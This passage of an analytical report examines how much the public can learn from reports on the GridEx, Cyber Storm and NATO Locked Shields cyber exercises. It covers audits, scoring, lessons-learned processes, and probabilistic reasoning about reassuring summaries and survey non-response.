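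SecurityWeek (2025) attributed the growth since 2023 partly to new ways of taking part, which were meant to make GridEx more accessible, and quoted a 70% rise in participation by small and medium-sized organisations. This is probably good for the grid, since small utilities have fewer security staff and may have more to learn. But it makes GridEx VIII harder to compare with earlier editions, because a town's electricity department with four players counts as one organisation, as does a company that supplies several states. Multiplying 370 organisations by GridEx VII's 60 players per organisation would therefore give an unreliable estimate of 22,000 participants.

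The report also maps the participants in distributed play by state and province, and shows the change since GridEx VII. According to RTO Insider's caption, organisations with operations in several places count only where they have their headquarters. American Electric Power, for example, is based in Ohio and supplies eleven states, so if it took part as one organisation, the map would show it only in Ohio. The number for a state may therefore reflect where companies have their head offices, and a low number doesn't mean that the state's grid went untested.

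### What happens to the recommendations

After GridEx VII, Manny Cancel, then the head of E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons were of "no use if we don't put them into practice", according to Daily Energy Insider. E-ISAC was developing an action plan for its partners in industry and government, and some participants had already begun to carry out recommendations. Texas RE (2024) lists following up on action items among Sythe's duties.

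The action plan was a separate document, still in preparation after the report came out, so the report's readers got the recommendations without the plan for carrying them out. The executives could learn more because they met again before publication and could question E-ISAC in private. Outsiders would need both the plan and a later account of which actions were complete to know whether the exercise had changed anything.

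Officials gave similar assurances in 2022, when representatives of NERC and the federal government said that GridEx VI had helped the industry prepare for current threats (RTO Insider, *NERC: GridEx Lessons Already In Use*). They may well have been right. Utilities were then worried about Russian cyber attacks after the invasion of Ukraine, and people who had recently practised for an attack by a foreign state were presumably better prepared. But the claim came from organisations that run or support the exercise, and it would be difficult to disprove.

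The 2020 GridEx V report recommended work on technology that would keep communications running in a crisis. Four years later, the executives in GridEx VII again recommended that the industry look at ways to maintain voice and data links. The earlier work may have gone well and the new scenario exposed a different weakness, or very little may have happened. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what equipment utilities had installed since 2020 and whether it worked when players tried to use it in 2023.

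## Cyber Storm: public reports, released files and an outside audit

Outsiders are more likely to learn what became of a lesson from Cyber Storm than one from GridEx. A federal agency runs Cyber Storm, so the public can request its files and government auditors can inspect them. For the first exercise, in February 2006, outsiders eventually had public findings, a batch of internal files and an audit. For recent exercises, they depend mainly on the reports CISA publishes.

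### The ninth exercise

In the April 2024 scenario, a fictitious group called the NS9 Snakes attacked players' cloud services (computing rented from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft). The attackers got in through weaknesses that the customers had left open. More than 200 organisations played for three days, including 30 private ones from food and agriculture, the sector the exercise concentrated on. CISA published its report that September.

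CISA drew its findings from observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefings, the hotwash, an after-action meeting and problems that came up during planning. These sources are broader than the survey behind the GridEx VII report, but many of the observers probably worked for the organisations they were observing. CISA's *Cyber Storm VI* says that each organisation taking part in the sixth exercise, in 2018, supplied its own "controller/evaluator", who watched from the employer's site and joined two conference calls a day with the control cell. These evaluators would have understood their own systems better than an outsider, but they also had to go on working with colleagues who had made mistakes. CISA encouraged them to use its evaluation guide and fill in a questionnaire, but apparently couldn't make them do either.

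The eight findings from 2024 were, in brief:

1. Cloud companies and their customers have different ideas about who is responsible for security.
2. Organisations' response plans still have single points of failure and don't connect technical staff well with business leaders.
3. Companies might report attacks sooner if the government shared more information, faster.
4. They want a simpler way to report attacks to the government.
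5. The arrangements for federal coordination in a major attack aren't well understood.
6. Governments need better ways to share information with one another during an attack.
7. Participants value the centres that share information within industries and states, and think they could be more useful.
8. People coordinate better when they already know each other.

An experienced official could have written most of this list before the exercise began. The text under each heading is more informative. For example, cloud companies staffed a desk during the exercise to take calls from customers under attack, but received considerably fewer than expected. CISA gives several possible reasons: some organisations had their own experts and may not have needed help, an exercise can't fully reproduce how customers and suppliers would behave, and some players hadn't discovered that they had a cloud problem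 by the time the exercise ended.

That last reason could be the most alarming result in the report, because the exercise simulated an attack on cloud services and some of the targets hadn't found it after three days. It could also result from the way the exercise was scripted. Each organisation's planners help write its injects, and some may have scheduled the decisive clue for late on the last day. CISA doesn't say how many organisations were late or why, so the result is hard to interpret.

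Other passages are clearer. Some organisations lost their main means of communication and had no backup on record, which made coordination slow and difficult. CISA published both the advice to arrange a backup and the failure that prompted it.

The federal government had trouble as well. Players who reported an attack heard nothing back. When officials scored the attack's severity, some important agencies gave no input because they didn't have the resources to take part. CISA and its partners settled on "High", but the Cyber Response Group, which the National Security Council convenes, thought an attack of this size should realistically count as "Severe", the next level up. CISA acknowledges that the agencies' absence would be a significant concern in a real crisis.

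### Anonymous companies and recognisable agencies

An annex to the report lists more than 100 private organisations that took part, including Bank of America and Hershey, but the findings refer to "some organizations", "many organizations" or "multiple organizations". Readers therefore cannot tell which participants had no backup communications, for example.

As with GridEx, the organisers could have given numbers without names. A finding such as "eleven of the 100 companies had no backup" would expose nobody and would give the next exercise a figure to improve on. In the same report, CISA quotes a similar count from an unrelated audit, in which 13 of 21 bodies said that limits on sharing sensitive information were a problem.

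CISA has also published percentages from its own questionnaires when the answers were flattering. After the 2018 exercise, it announced that 99% of respondents had found taking part valuable and that 98% expected to be better prepared as a result, but it didn't say how many people had responded. The questionnaires also asked about areas for improvement, and the report describes those answers only with words such as "some" and "many". CISA may have asked those questions in a form that produced comments instead of countable answers. If so, it could easily add a few yes-or-no questions.

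Government agencies are easier to recognise because often only one of them does a particular job. CISA discloses that several of its offices work with foreign governments and that it was unclear which should be the main contact during an attack. It also notes, in gentle terms, that players could report attacks to the FBI but that this part of the exercise was "not as robust as it could have been due to resource constraints", so readers know which agency to ask about it.

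According to the report, participants also thought that most of the agencies responsible for particular industries, such as the Department of Agriculture for food, had neither the knowledge nor the resources to help coordinate the technical response to a cyber attack. There were a few exceptions, such as the Department of Defense with its contractors. Some of the agencies agreed with this criticism. Their admission is useful to anyone deciding how much to rely on a national plan that gives these agencies a large role.

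Participants from across the exercise, including the intelligence agencies, also complained that officials had spent too long deciding how to label information under the Traffic Light Protocol. Much of what officials were trying to protect was already public or had come from private companies. Officials who are this cautious with warnings during a simulated emergency are probably at least as cautious with a report that nobody urgently needs.

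### Thirty-nine recommendations and no deadlines

The report on the ninth exercise ends with a consolidated list of 39 recommendations, none of which has a deadline. CISA calls them "stakeholder-derived" and says participants offered them, which leaves open whether CISA agrees with them.

Five of the 39 recommendations mention CISA by name, and three of those are for it to "continue" doing something. The most useful of the five is that CISA should identify a lead for international coordination during an attack. Somebody could check with one email whether it has chosen one. Most of the other recommendations are as vague as those from GridEx, such as the one that lead federal agencies "should review roles and responsibilities".

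Outsiders can see what participants asked for but not what CISA agreed to do. CISA may well have an internal improvement plan, since the HSEEP model includes one. Publishing the part that covers CISA's own tasks would not embarrass any company.

### Which problems came back

In its report on the 2018 exercise, CISA wrote that the "true value" of a Cyber Storm lies in the lessons and the action people take on them. Outsiders can look for that action by comparing reports from different years. The table compares the 2018 and 2024 reports with CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022).

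The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016, sets out which federal agencies do what in a major attack. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group is the temporary body that is supposed to coordinate the agencies' work.

| Subject | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National response plan | Few links to private companies early in an attack | Companies made little use of it, and it was older than CISA | Participants didn't understand federal coordination well |
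| Coordination group | Never fully formed, because of a lack of time and a real incident | Formed and held several daily calls | Officials recommended it, but time ran out before players saw it fully at work |
| Secret and sensitive information | Agencies declassified it faster and with more context | Timely declassification was still difficult | Officials withheld it from people they had already vetted |
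| Press and social media | One of four findings | One of five findings | No finding of its own |
| Backup communications | Not a main theme | Recommended | Some organisations had none on record |

Repeated findings are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. Planners choose the objectives in advance, and all three exercises had one about sharing information. An exercise designed to expose problems with information sharing will usually expose some. The participants also changed, as CISA brought in critical manufacturing in 2018, water in 2022 and a large contingent from food and agriculture in 2024. Newcomers may have made mistakes that returning participants had stopped making.

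Mostly the same federal agencies play each time, so they don't have that excuse. The row on the coordination group is therefore the most troubling. Two of these three exercises ended before the group was fully working, so most players never found out what it would do for them. An exercise of only three days could start later in the crisis, with the group already in place. Participants in 2024 asked for more practice with the group.

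The press no longer features in the main findings, which may mean that organisations have got better at dealing with it. In 2022, CISA noted that some had arrived with prepared statements and named spokespeople, unlike in earlier exercises. But the press may also be absent because publicity mattered less in the scenario.

None of the three reports goes through the previous exercise's recommendations and gives the outcome of each. The 2022 report comes closest, with a few remarks. For example, it says that agencies had become better since 2020 at issuing joint warnings with foreign partners, and that the intelligence agencies had participated more fully, as players in earlier exercises had wanted.

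The response plan is an exception because readers can follow its progress through the reports themselves. The 2018 exercise exposed a gap between the plan and private companies. In 2022, participants recommended that CISA consult companies when it revised the plan, and CISA noted that Congress had directed it to update the plan every two years. In September 2024, more than six years after the 2018 exercise, CISA wrote that a draft would soon be out for comment.

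### Two versions of the same report

CISA describes both a public report and a fuller one for the eighth Cyber Storm exercise. Readers of a public exercise report usually have to guess whether a fuller version exists.

The participants' version contains the full findings with examples, the lessons and the recommendations. It also has an annex for each of the eight working groups, which included one for the states, one for foreign governments and three for different sets of industries. The public version has "high-level findings" and what CISA calls the exercise's "productive achievements", but not the annexes. All participants vetted it before release.

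CISA also intended the public version to show the exercise's successes, so it differs from the participants' version in more than its level of detail. This is probably why a long list of achievements comes before the findings. The examples in the participants' version are probably less positive, though that doesn't make the public findings false.

CISA also describes how it arrived at the wording. The planning team first wrote a short "Quick Look Report" with initial findings. About 200 of the more than 2,000 participants then discussed these at a two-hour online meeting, which CISA says led to only "minor refinements". This slightly eases the concern that participants remove uncomfortable material in review. However, they had several further chances to edit the documents in private, and CISA doesn't describe what they changed.

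All these documents should be in CISA's files, so a member of the public can request them by name. A request for "the Cyber Storm VIII Participant After-Action Report, its working group annexes and the Quick Look Report" would be clearer to officials than a request for everything on the exercise. CISA would probably black out a good deal, but comparing even a censored copy with the public version would show which subjects CISA had dropped.

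A classified exercise called Ice Storm ran alongside the 2018 and 2022 Cyber Storm exercises. Intelligence officials played it and passed unclassified extracts to the Cyber Storm players. Any report on Ice Storm is likely to be classified too, so a request for it would be much less likely to succeed.

### The files from the first exercise

The Associated Press requested files on the first Cyber Storm and waited nearly two years for them. In early 2008 it received 328 pages, mostly blacked out.

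The legible parts of the released files show that some players attacked the computers the organisers were using to run the exercise. These players were the government and corporate experts whose job was to fend off attacks, and the organisers had to tell them to stop.

The incident was probably less dangerous than it sounds. Government auditors later noted that the department had run the exercise mainly on a separate network to protect real systems. But it could have affected the results, because a player who got into the control computers might have been able to read the next day's injects and appear better prepared than they were. The released material doesn't establish that this happened.

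The Department of Homeland Security, which ran Cyber Storm before CISA existed, had described the exercise quite differently in 2006. In a press release about its public findings, DHS emphasised that more than 110 agencies, companies and other organisations had helped plan and carry out the exercise, and said it was already working with its partners to apply the lessons. The findings covered matters such as coordination between agencies, access to information and public relations.

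None of the eight findings concerned the players' attack on the control computers. The episode would have fitted in the finding about the exercise programme itself, but that finding dealt with the need for regular exercises. The organisers clearly knew about the attack. They may have left it out because it was embarrassing, or because they thought, quite reasonably, that a prank taught them nothing about how the country would cope with a real attack.

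The public findings were probably more useful than the files for learning about the country's defences. For example, the department disclosed that information and questions had overwhelmed US-CERT, its own emergency response team. It also found that many participants had relied on communications that an attacker could disable. The files alone would hardly have been worth such a long wait, though nobody could have known that without seeing them.

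### Auditors count the corrective actions

Two members of the House of Representatives, Bennie Thompson and James Langevin, had asked about the exercises. For its report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, obtained the department's list of actions arising from the first Cyber Storm and asked for proof that the department had carried them out.

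The list contained 66 actions. This was their status in June 2008, more than two years after the exercise:

| Status | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Complete, with evidence that satisfied the auditors | 42 |
| Complete according to the department, but without enough evidence | 1 |
| Under way, with no completion date | 16 |
| Planned, with a completion date | 7 |

The department had finished just under two-thirds of the work. The 16 actions without a completion date are more worrying than the seven it hadn't started, because nobody could tell if they were late. One of the 16 was to give information-sharing centres guidance on how to talk to the public about cyber security.

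Nextgov's *Watchdog agency cites flaws in DHS cybersecurity program* (2008) reported that the department had completed 43 actions, which was the department's own count. The auditors accepted the evidence for 42 of them, which suggests that the department's account of its progress was mostly honest.

The department had listed its actions under the eight lessons, for a total of 121 entries. The auditors found that 55 of these were repeats, which left 66 separate actions. A progress report based on the longer list would have counted some of the same meetings two or three times.

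GAO also printed the list in an appendix, so outsiders could see something close to an improvement plan.

The department held a second exercise in March 2008, before the audit came out. It cost about $6.4 million, compared with $3.7 million for the first. GAO staff attended and interviewed some of the people involved. Many participants thought the exercise was worthwhile because it led them to update their contact lists and improve their response. But many of the problems resembled those of 2006, including the difficulty of sharing classified information. The interviews covered only three federal agencies, three industries and one representative of the states, so they are weak evidence about the exercise as a whole, but they are enough to show that the department spent part of the money on learning things it already knew.

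GAO recommended that the department finish all the actions before the third exercise. The department agreed and met the deadline. By September 2010, it had shown that all 66 were complete, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

This is the best evidence in the Cyber Storm record that a published check can prompt a department to act, although the department might have finished the work anyway. It's much weaker evidence that the work solved the problems, because many of the 66 actions were meetings, new procedures, equipment purchases or smaller exercises. It's much easier for an auditor to confirm that a meeting took place than that the people who attended would share a secret warning more quickly in a crisis.

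The later reports give some reason to doubt that the department's fixes lasted. In 2006, participants wanted officials to downgrade classified information so that more people could use it, and they found that too many communications had no safe backup. Both complaints recurred in 2022 and 2024, long after the department had completed every action on its list. The technology and the participants had changed a great deal by then, so the old fixes may have worked for a while. A better test would have been to measure, for example, how many hours it took to pass on a classified warning in 2006 and in each later exercise.

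### Congress and the tenth exercise

Members of Congress could ask for such a measurement more easily than a journalist could. According to CISA, Cyber Storm has since 2022 been the National Cyber Exercise under Section 1744 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The public reports on the eighth and ninth exercises both mention this legal basis, but neither refers to a separate account for Congress, so readers cannot tell from them whether any committee received the participants' version or a list of corrective actions.

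CISA published its last two reports about five months after the exercises, so if the tenth exercise kept to its autumn 2026 schedule, a report would be due around spring 2027. Readers can easily look in it for evidence that the coordination group started work before the exercise ended and that foreign governments knew whom to call at CISA.

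## NATO exercises: detailed scores inside, rankings and press releases outside

Locked Shields produces measurements that GridEx and Cyber Storm mostly lack, because every blue team defends a copy of the same network and CCDCOE scores nearly everything the defenders do. The teams get detailed feedback on their scores, but CCDCOE's public announcements contain little more than the names of the top three teams and some general remarks.

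### How a team wins and loses points

Besides the red and blue teams, Ottis describes a green team that runs the infrastructure, a yellow team that keeps track of the overall situation, and a white team that controls the scenario and the scoring. A user simulation team plays the people who rely on the blue teams' systems.

| What CCDCOE scores | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|
| Whether each service is online | Software that checks automatically |
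| Whether people can actually use the service | User simulation team |
| Whether attackers stole data or altered a system | Red team |
| Reports, dealings with the media, answers to legal problems and forensic tasks | Exercise staff |

Different scorers can catch different failures. Suppose a blue team protects a payment website by blocking most of the internet. The scoring software might still find the website online, but the simulated customers couldn't pay. If only the software's check counted, the team would earn points for a defence that no real company could accept.

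*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, reports that some of the red team's attacks are automated and that the organisers use event logs to decide whether these succeeded. (TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures.) Legal and media answers need human judgement, so the markers attach an explanation, which teams can use to improve during the exercise.

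The final ranking also depends on how much each part counts. For example, team A might get 90 out of 100 for technical defence and 50 for everything else, while team B gets 70 and 80. A wins 78 to 73 if the technical part is worth 70% of the total, but B wins 75 to 70 if the two parts count equally. Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022) used Locked Shields as their case study in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* and warned that a poor scoring system can cause discontent and distract participants from the exercise's purpose.

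CCDCOE has changed what its scoring rewards. In early editions, teams could earn extra points for cooperating. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, wrote that this was hard to measure meaningfully and to reconcile with a competition. In 2025, CCDCOE redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration and resilience. This makes sense if the aim is to get allies to help each other, but it makes the scores harder to compare over time. A team that did better in 2025 than in 2024 may have improved, or the new rules may have suited it. The systems and attacks also change each year, so the scores are much better for comparing teams within one exercise than for tracking a country's progress.

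### What CCDCOE published in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 column below comes from CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). The 2026 column combines SecurityWeek's account with Rozouvan's *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (2026). Rozouvan interviewed a CCDCOE representative for Janes, a defence publisher.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
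|---|---|---|
| Nations | 41 | 41 |
| People | More than 4,000 | More than 4,000 |
| Blue teams | 17 | 16 |
| Highest-scoring teams | Germany and Singapore; Poland and France; Italy, Slovenia and the United States | France and Sweden; Latvia and Singapore; Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland |
| Scenario | New: cloud infrastructure, injects about quantum computing and "AI-driven narratives" | Systems included air defence, electronic voting, 5G networks, satellite management and power grids |
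| Officials' remarks | Defence must be "united, agile, and always evolving" | Teams were strong at detecting attacks and should now apply the lessons at home |

The 2025 announcement lists 31 companies and other partners but doesn't give any team scores. It also leaves out how many attacks succeeded, how long services stayed online and how far apart the best and worst teams were. A ranking is hard to interpret without knowing that gap. If the top team scored 80%, a last-place score of 75% would be no cause for concern, but the governments behind a team that scored 20% would need to explain the result. CCDCOE could publish the highest and lowest scores without naming the teams.

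In the most specific remark from 2026, the representative told Rozouvan that the most novel lesson was how much large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) now help both attackers and defenders when they have few restrictions. The representative called them a "massive force multiplier" that hadn't existed in its current form a year earlier. This could be one of the most important findings from any recent cyber exercise, but the interview includes no numbers to support it, or to show whether the models helped attackers more than defenders or whether the teams that used them most got better scores. CCDCOE may well be able to answer these questions, since it has every team's results and could ask each team what tools it used.

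Observers from other organisations don't necessarily add much. NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence sent one to the 2024 exercise and published a "trip report" (NATO C2COE, 2024). It gives the number of participants, mentions AI and 5G, and links to CCDCOE's announcement, but contains no observations about command and control.

### From a winner to three leading teams

Public reports of the results used to say who won. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA, 2013) reported that a NATO team had come first and the Estonian team second, and The Stack (2022) still named Finland as the single winner. CCDCOE's 2025 announcement lists three "highest-scoring teams" without naming a winner, and SecurityWeek listed the top three of 2026 "in no particular order".

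CCDCOE deliberately plays down the competition. Its *Locked Shields 2024 demonstrated the real power of cooperative defence* (2024) describes the scores as feedback that helps teams develop and compare themselves with others. Governments may also be more willing to send a team if nobody will announce that it came last.

Governments can still disclose their own results, and some disclose unimpressive ones. The U.S. Army's *W.Va. Guard, DISA and academia team up to lead U.S. team* (2022) reported that the American team had finished 15th out of 24. An article in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator reported that a joint German and Dutch team placed 10th overall in 2015 and third in a separate forensic challenge. The Spanish Defence Staff was vaguer about 2026, reporting a "mid-range" result. Outsiders could compile such announcements into an incomplete ranking, but it would probably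 make the participants look better than they are, because teams that do well have more reason to issue press releases.

The teams have also changed. *Locked Shields 2013*, a CCDCOE presentation (Kasak, 2013), describes blue teams of about ten people plus one or two legal advisers, in an exercise involving 250 people overall. The American team in 2022 had more than 100 members. The number of blue teams fell from 24 in 2022 to 16 in 2026, with 41 nations sharing the 16 places. When four countries defend a network together and finish in the top three, the result doesn't show which of them did the work.

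Comparing several years helps a little. France was on a top-three team in 2024 (with Estonia), 2025 (with Poland) and 2026 (with Sweden). If the results were pure luck and each country belonged to one team a year, any particular country would have about a 1 in 180 chance of finishing in the top three all three times. But with around 40 countries taking part, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly 1 in 5. France's record is therefore decent evidence that its people are good at Locked Shields, though far from proof.

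### A contractor's results from 2012

One of the most detailed public documents about a Locked Shields exercise is *Locked Shields* (Schütz and Burschka, 2012), which reports the results for RUAG, a Swiss defence contractor. RUAG took part in the 2012 exercise to test Tranalyzer, its software for finding suspicious patterns in network traffic. The report is in the US military's online research library, marked as approved for public release.

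RUAG's access was unusually good. It had recordings of traffic from the red team and all the blue teams, and the red team provided the time, source and target of its attacks. RUAG could therefore check which attacks its software had detected. It did the same for Snort, a widely used free program that compares traffic with a list of known attacks. ESOM in the table is RUAG's experimental AI component, which groups similar traffic.

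| Software | Average detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snort, adapted to the exercise network | 34% | 100% |
| Snort, not adapted | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Tranalyzer, adapted | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Tranalyzer, not adapted | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| ESOM | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The rate is the number of correct detections divided by what the report calls "total events", presumably the attacks in the red team's log. False alarms don't lower the rate, which matters because ESOM produced about 6.1 million alerts over the two days and Snort about 1.7 million, far more than any team could read.

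RUAG concluded that the exercise had proved its technology effective, a generous reading of a table in which the free alternative did more than five times as well. Schütz and Burschka give reasons for the low rates. Virtual machines crashed, losing the data for two of the blue teams, and timing errors in other recordings interfered with the software. RUAG's programs also detected some unusual attacks that Snort had missed. These may be fair excuses, but readers can judge them only because RUAG published the numbers along with the conclusion.

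According to the report, adapted Snort did relatively well because most of the red team's attacks were well known and already on its list. So, at least in 2012, a blue team could have caught a fair share of the attacks with free software and some careful preparation. The report doesn't show whether any team did this, because RUAG was measuring the software rather than the defenders.

Researchers have since looked to Locked Shields as a source of training data. AI systems that detect intrusions need examples of both attacks and normal traffic, and old examples become less useful as attackers change their methods. In CCDCOE's *14th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2022), Emre Halisdemir and four colleagues proposed a solution based on the exercise. Locked Shields is well suited to this because the red team knows what it attacked and when, whereas a company that records its own traffic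 can't be sure which parts were malicious.

### Researchers who got inside

Ottis describes academic access to Locked Shields as "limited, but possible". Much of the resulting research comes from Tallinn University of Technology, where he is a professor. He also works on the white team and supervised Tammsoo's thesis. These ties probably make it easier to get data, but they also give readers some reason to wonder how critical the research will be. Several of the researchers have, however, criticised how exercises measure performance.

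Tammsoo had the best material for learning how teams defended themselves. He used scores from the official 2024 Final Exercise Report, which is Locked Shields' nearest equivalent to a full after-action report, and interviewed important members of blue teams. He concluded that successful teams used automation effectively, coordinated well internally while staying flexible, and balanced prevention with detection and response. He also identified problems, including communication bottlenecks and too little preparation.

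These conclusions are about as general as those in the Cyber Storm reports, but the thesis supports them with much more evidence, including a table of performance scores and separate evaluations of four teams. The main weakness is that the explanations come from the players, who may credit automation for a good result or blame a lack of preparation for a bad one, whether or not these made the difference. Members of the same team also gave identical ratings of how prepared they had been, perhaps because they really agreed or perhaps because they had discussed it beforehand.

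Tammsoo refers to the teams by letters, such as F and P. Somebody determined could probably still identify a few of them, because CCDCOE had already named the three highest-scoring teams of 2024. The thesis also gives team sizes from the official report, and governments sometimes announce how many people they sent. CCDCOE would face the same problem if it published an anonymous table, but could reduce it by leaving out the team sizes.

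Another thesis, *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, examined Locked Shields and Crossed Swords, CCDCOE's exercise for attackers. It starts from the complaint that evidence of learning at such exercises is often anecdotal and that nobody has validated it. Scores alone can't show learning, because a winning team of experts might have learned less than the team that came last. To measure learning, researchers would need to test participants' skills before the exercise as well as during it.

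Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, reviewed how Locked Shields had developed and what it had achieved in a 2022 case study. In their shorter article, Smeets and Achberger describe an organiser showing a government delegation around the control room in May 2019, with a large scoreboard on the wall. The delegation could presumably see more of the scores that day than the public did afterwards.

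Smeets and Achberger also doubt that a winning score means as much as the press releases suggest. Locked Shields lasts only a few days and concentrates on highly disruptive attacks, whereas real attackers may spend months inside a network before doing any damage. The exercise may therefore give officials the wrong idea of what cyber conflict is like. A high score shows that a team can cope with a few days of intense attacks, but it is little evidence that the team would notice an intruder who stayed quiet for months.

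Participants can see the organisers' findings without a research project. In an interview that Allen published on RIPE Labs, a website about how the internet works, a member of Sweden's 2023 team said that its subteams had read after-action reports to prepare. The exercise is unclassified, so secrecy law probably doesn't stop CCDCOE from publishing these reports. CCDCOE may simply prefer to give them to people who are going to play. It also has a reason to be cautious, because a detailed account of this year's attacks could help a future team that didn't take part if the red team reuses its methods.

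### Cyber Coalition and NATO's lessons-learned system

Locked Shields is only loosely a NATO exercise, because CCDCOE is outside NATO's command structure, as Janes' *Locked Shields cyber exercise practices for loss of satellites* (2021) notes. NATO's own exercise is Cyber Coalition. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters responsible for preparing for future wars, runs it every year, and CCDCOE helps to plan and carry it out, according to CCDCOE (2012). Cyber Coalition mainly gives national and NATO staff practice in working together during an attack, and there are no rankings to publish because it isn't a contest.

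Its findings can go into the system that NATO uses for lessons from all its operations and exercises. Suppose a country sends its allies a warning during Cyber Coalition and two of them can't open the file. In outline, this should happen:

1. Somebody writes down what happened, as an *observation*.
2. Analysts look for the cause, such as two incompatible pieces of software, and propose a remedy and a body to carry it out. NATO calls the result a *lesson identified*.
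3. A commander or committee with the necessary authority approves the remedy and assigns the work.
4. The responsible body makes the change, and somebody checks that it has solved the problem, perhaps at the next exercise. Only then does NATO call it a *lesson learned*.

NATO's distinction between a lesson identified and a lesson learned is a good one, and most public exercise reports ignore it. Nearly everything that GridEx and Cyber Storm publish as lessons would count, in NATO's terms, as lessons identified at best. NATO could tell the public a lot by stating how many lessons it identified in each Cyber Coalition and how many of those it has since learned.

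The Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Lisbon supports this process and manages an online portal where NATO keeps the results. The portal is meant for people who work for NATO or its members' governments and armed forces, and users need an account. NATO keeps classified findings on separate networks.

JALLC's *The Explorer* (2025), a free magazine, shows how useful a collection of lessons can be to insiders. NATO staff studied JALLC's past work on command while writing a long-term plan for how the alliance should fight. They found plenty about procedures and organisation but very little about how commanders make good decisions under uncertainty. Outsiders usually can't do this kind of research, because they would need access to the whole collection to see what it lacks. JALLC does release some material, such as a downloadable fact sheet on its 2016 report about NATO's surveillance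 aircraft.

Publishing more about Cyber Coalition would require governments to agree. NATO makes decisions by consensus, and a full report might contain information from more than thirty countries, each of which would normally have to consent to its release. For routine decisions, NATO often circulates a text and treats it as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. The published text is therefore likely to contain only what the most cautious government will accept.

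Participants in Cyber Storm can also soften a report's wording, but CISA can publish it without asking thirty governments for permission. It would be simpler for NATO members to publish findings about themselves. If a government's team took six hours to pass on a warning in Cyber Coalition, the government could generally say so without consulting its allies, provided it left out anything they had supplied.

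## How much an outsider can infer from a public summary

Suppose an organiser announces that a national exercise achieved its objective of testing emergency communications. This should reassure readers only to the extent that the organiser would have been less likely to announce it if the communications had worked poorly.

### What a reassuring sentence is worth

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) defines information as good news about a quality the reader can't observe if the information becomes more likely as that quality improves, and as neutral if it is equally likely whatever the quality. A period without breakdowns is good news about a machine because reliable machines are more likely to run without them. A reassuring sentence that an organiser prints after every exercise is neutral because it appears however the exercise went.

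Most sentences in public summaries are probably only weak evidence. In an invented example, 100 of 200 communications systems are ready for an attack. After exercises on all 200, the organisers print "objective achieved" for 95 of the ready systems and 85 of the unready ones. A system that gets the phrase then has a 53% chance of being ready (95 out of 180), compared with 50% for a system chosen at random.

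Suppose the organisers had set a threshold in advance, such as nine in ten control rooms reaching their backup sites within half an hour. If 80 of the ready systems and 20 of the unready ones pass, 80 of the 100 passes belong to ready systems. A pass therefore raises the probability that a system is ready from 50% to 80%.

The general rule is:

odds of readiness after reading = odds before × (chance of the statement if ready ÷ chance of the statement if unready)

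The fraction in brackets is 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.1, for "objective achieved" and 80 ÷ 20, or 4, for the pass.

Mild criticism can be much more informative than praise. If the organisers print "partially achieved" for all the remaining systems, they apply it to 5 ready systems and 15 unready ones, and the probability that a system with that label is ready falls to 25%. NERC used both phrases in its report on the fifth GridEx, and with numbers like these, the "partially achieved" objectives would deserve most of a reader's attention.

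A long list of objectives graded "achieved" is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten such grades would raise the probability to about 75% if they were independent, but an organiser who grades one objective generously will probably grade the others the same way, so the probability is likely to be much closer to 53%.

Outsiders don't know the real percentages, but they can estimate them roughly from past reports. If an organiser has printed "achieved" after every exercise, including those that exposed serious problems, the word evidently doesn't depend much on readiness. Even if the threshold for "achieved" is demanding, the result is evidence only about what the exercise tested. For example, control room staff who can reach their backup site in ten minutes may still have no way to contact the government.

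### What missing answers could hide

In NERC's survey after GridEx VII, about 42 of the 82 respondents (51%) had coordinated with their reliability coordinator. But 170 of the 252 participating organisations didn't respond, so that share may not hold for all participants.

If none of the 170 had coordinated, the true share would be 42 ÷ 252, or 17%. If all of them had, it would be (42 + 170) ÷ 252, or 84%. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other coordination figures:

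| Coordinated with | Among the 82 respondents | Lowest possible share of all 252 | Highest possible share of all 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | 42 (51%) | 17% | 84% |
| State or provincial government | 36 (44%) | 14% | 82% |
| Water utilities | 6 (7%) | 2% | 70% |

Each range is about 67 percentage points wide because 67% of the organisations didn't answer. Only more answers, or an assumption about the missing ones, can narrow it.

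If NERC had picked the 82 respondents at random, we could make the usual assumption that non-respondents resembled them, and the true share would probably lie between 42% and 60%. But the organisations chose whether to reply, and those that took the exercise seriously were probably more likely both to call their coordinator and to fill in the survey. A more cautious assumption is that non-respondents coordinated no more often than respondents, which gives a range of 17% to 51%. This could be wrong too, since a utility that spent two days calling its coordinator might have been too tired to fill in the survey.

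The 252 may also include organisations that did not play. RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* describes them as organisations that "registered to take part". If 30 of those that did not respond never played, the range for the players would be 19% to 82%.

NERC could have narrowed the range with little effort by calling 30 of the 170 organisations, chosen at random. If nine of those 30 had coordinated, the best estimate for all 252 would be 37%, with a likely range of 27% to 47%. NERC could also have asked the reliability coordinators which organisations had contacted them. North America has few coordinators, and together they might have been able to answer for nearly all the organisations.

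### Why silence can be bad news

An organiser who leaves a result out of a report has usually chosen to, whereas a survey respondent who doesn't reply may have forgotten. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that readers should assume the worst about a result left out deliberately.

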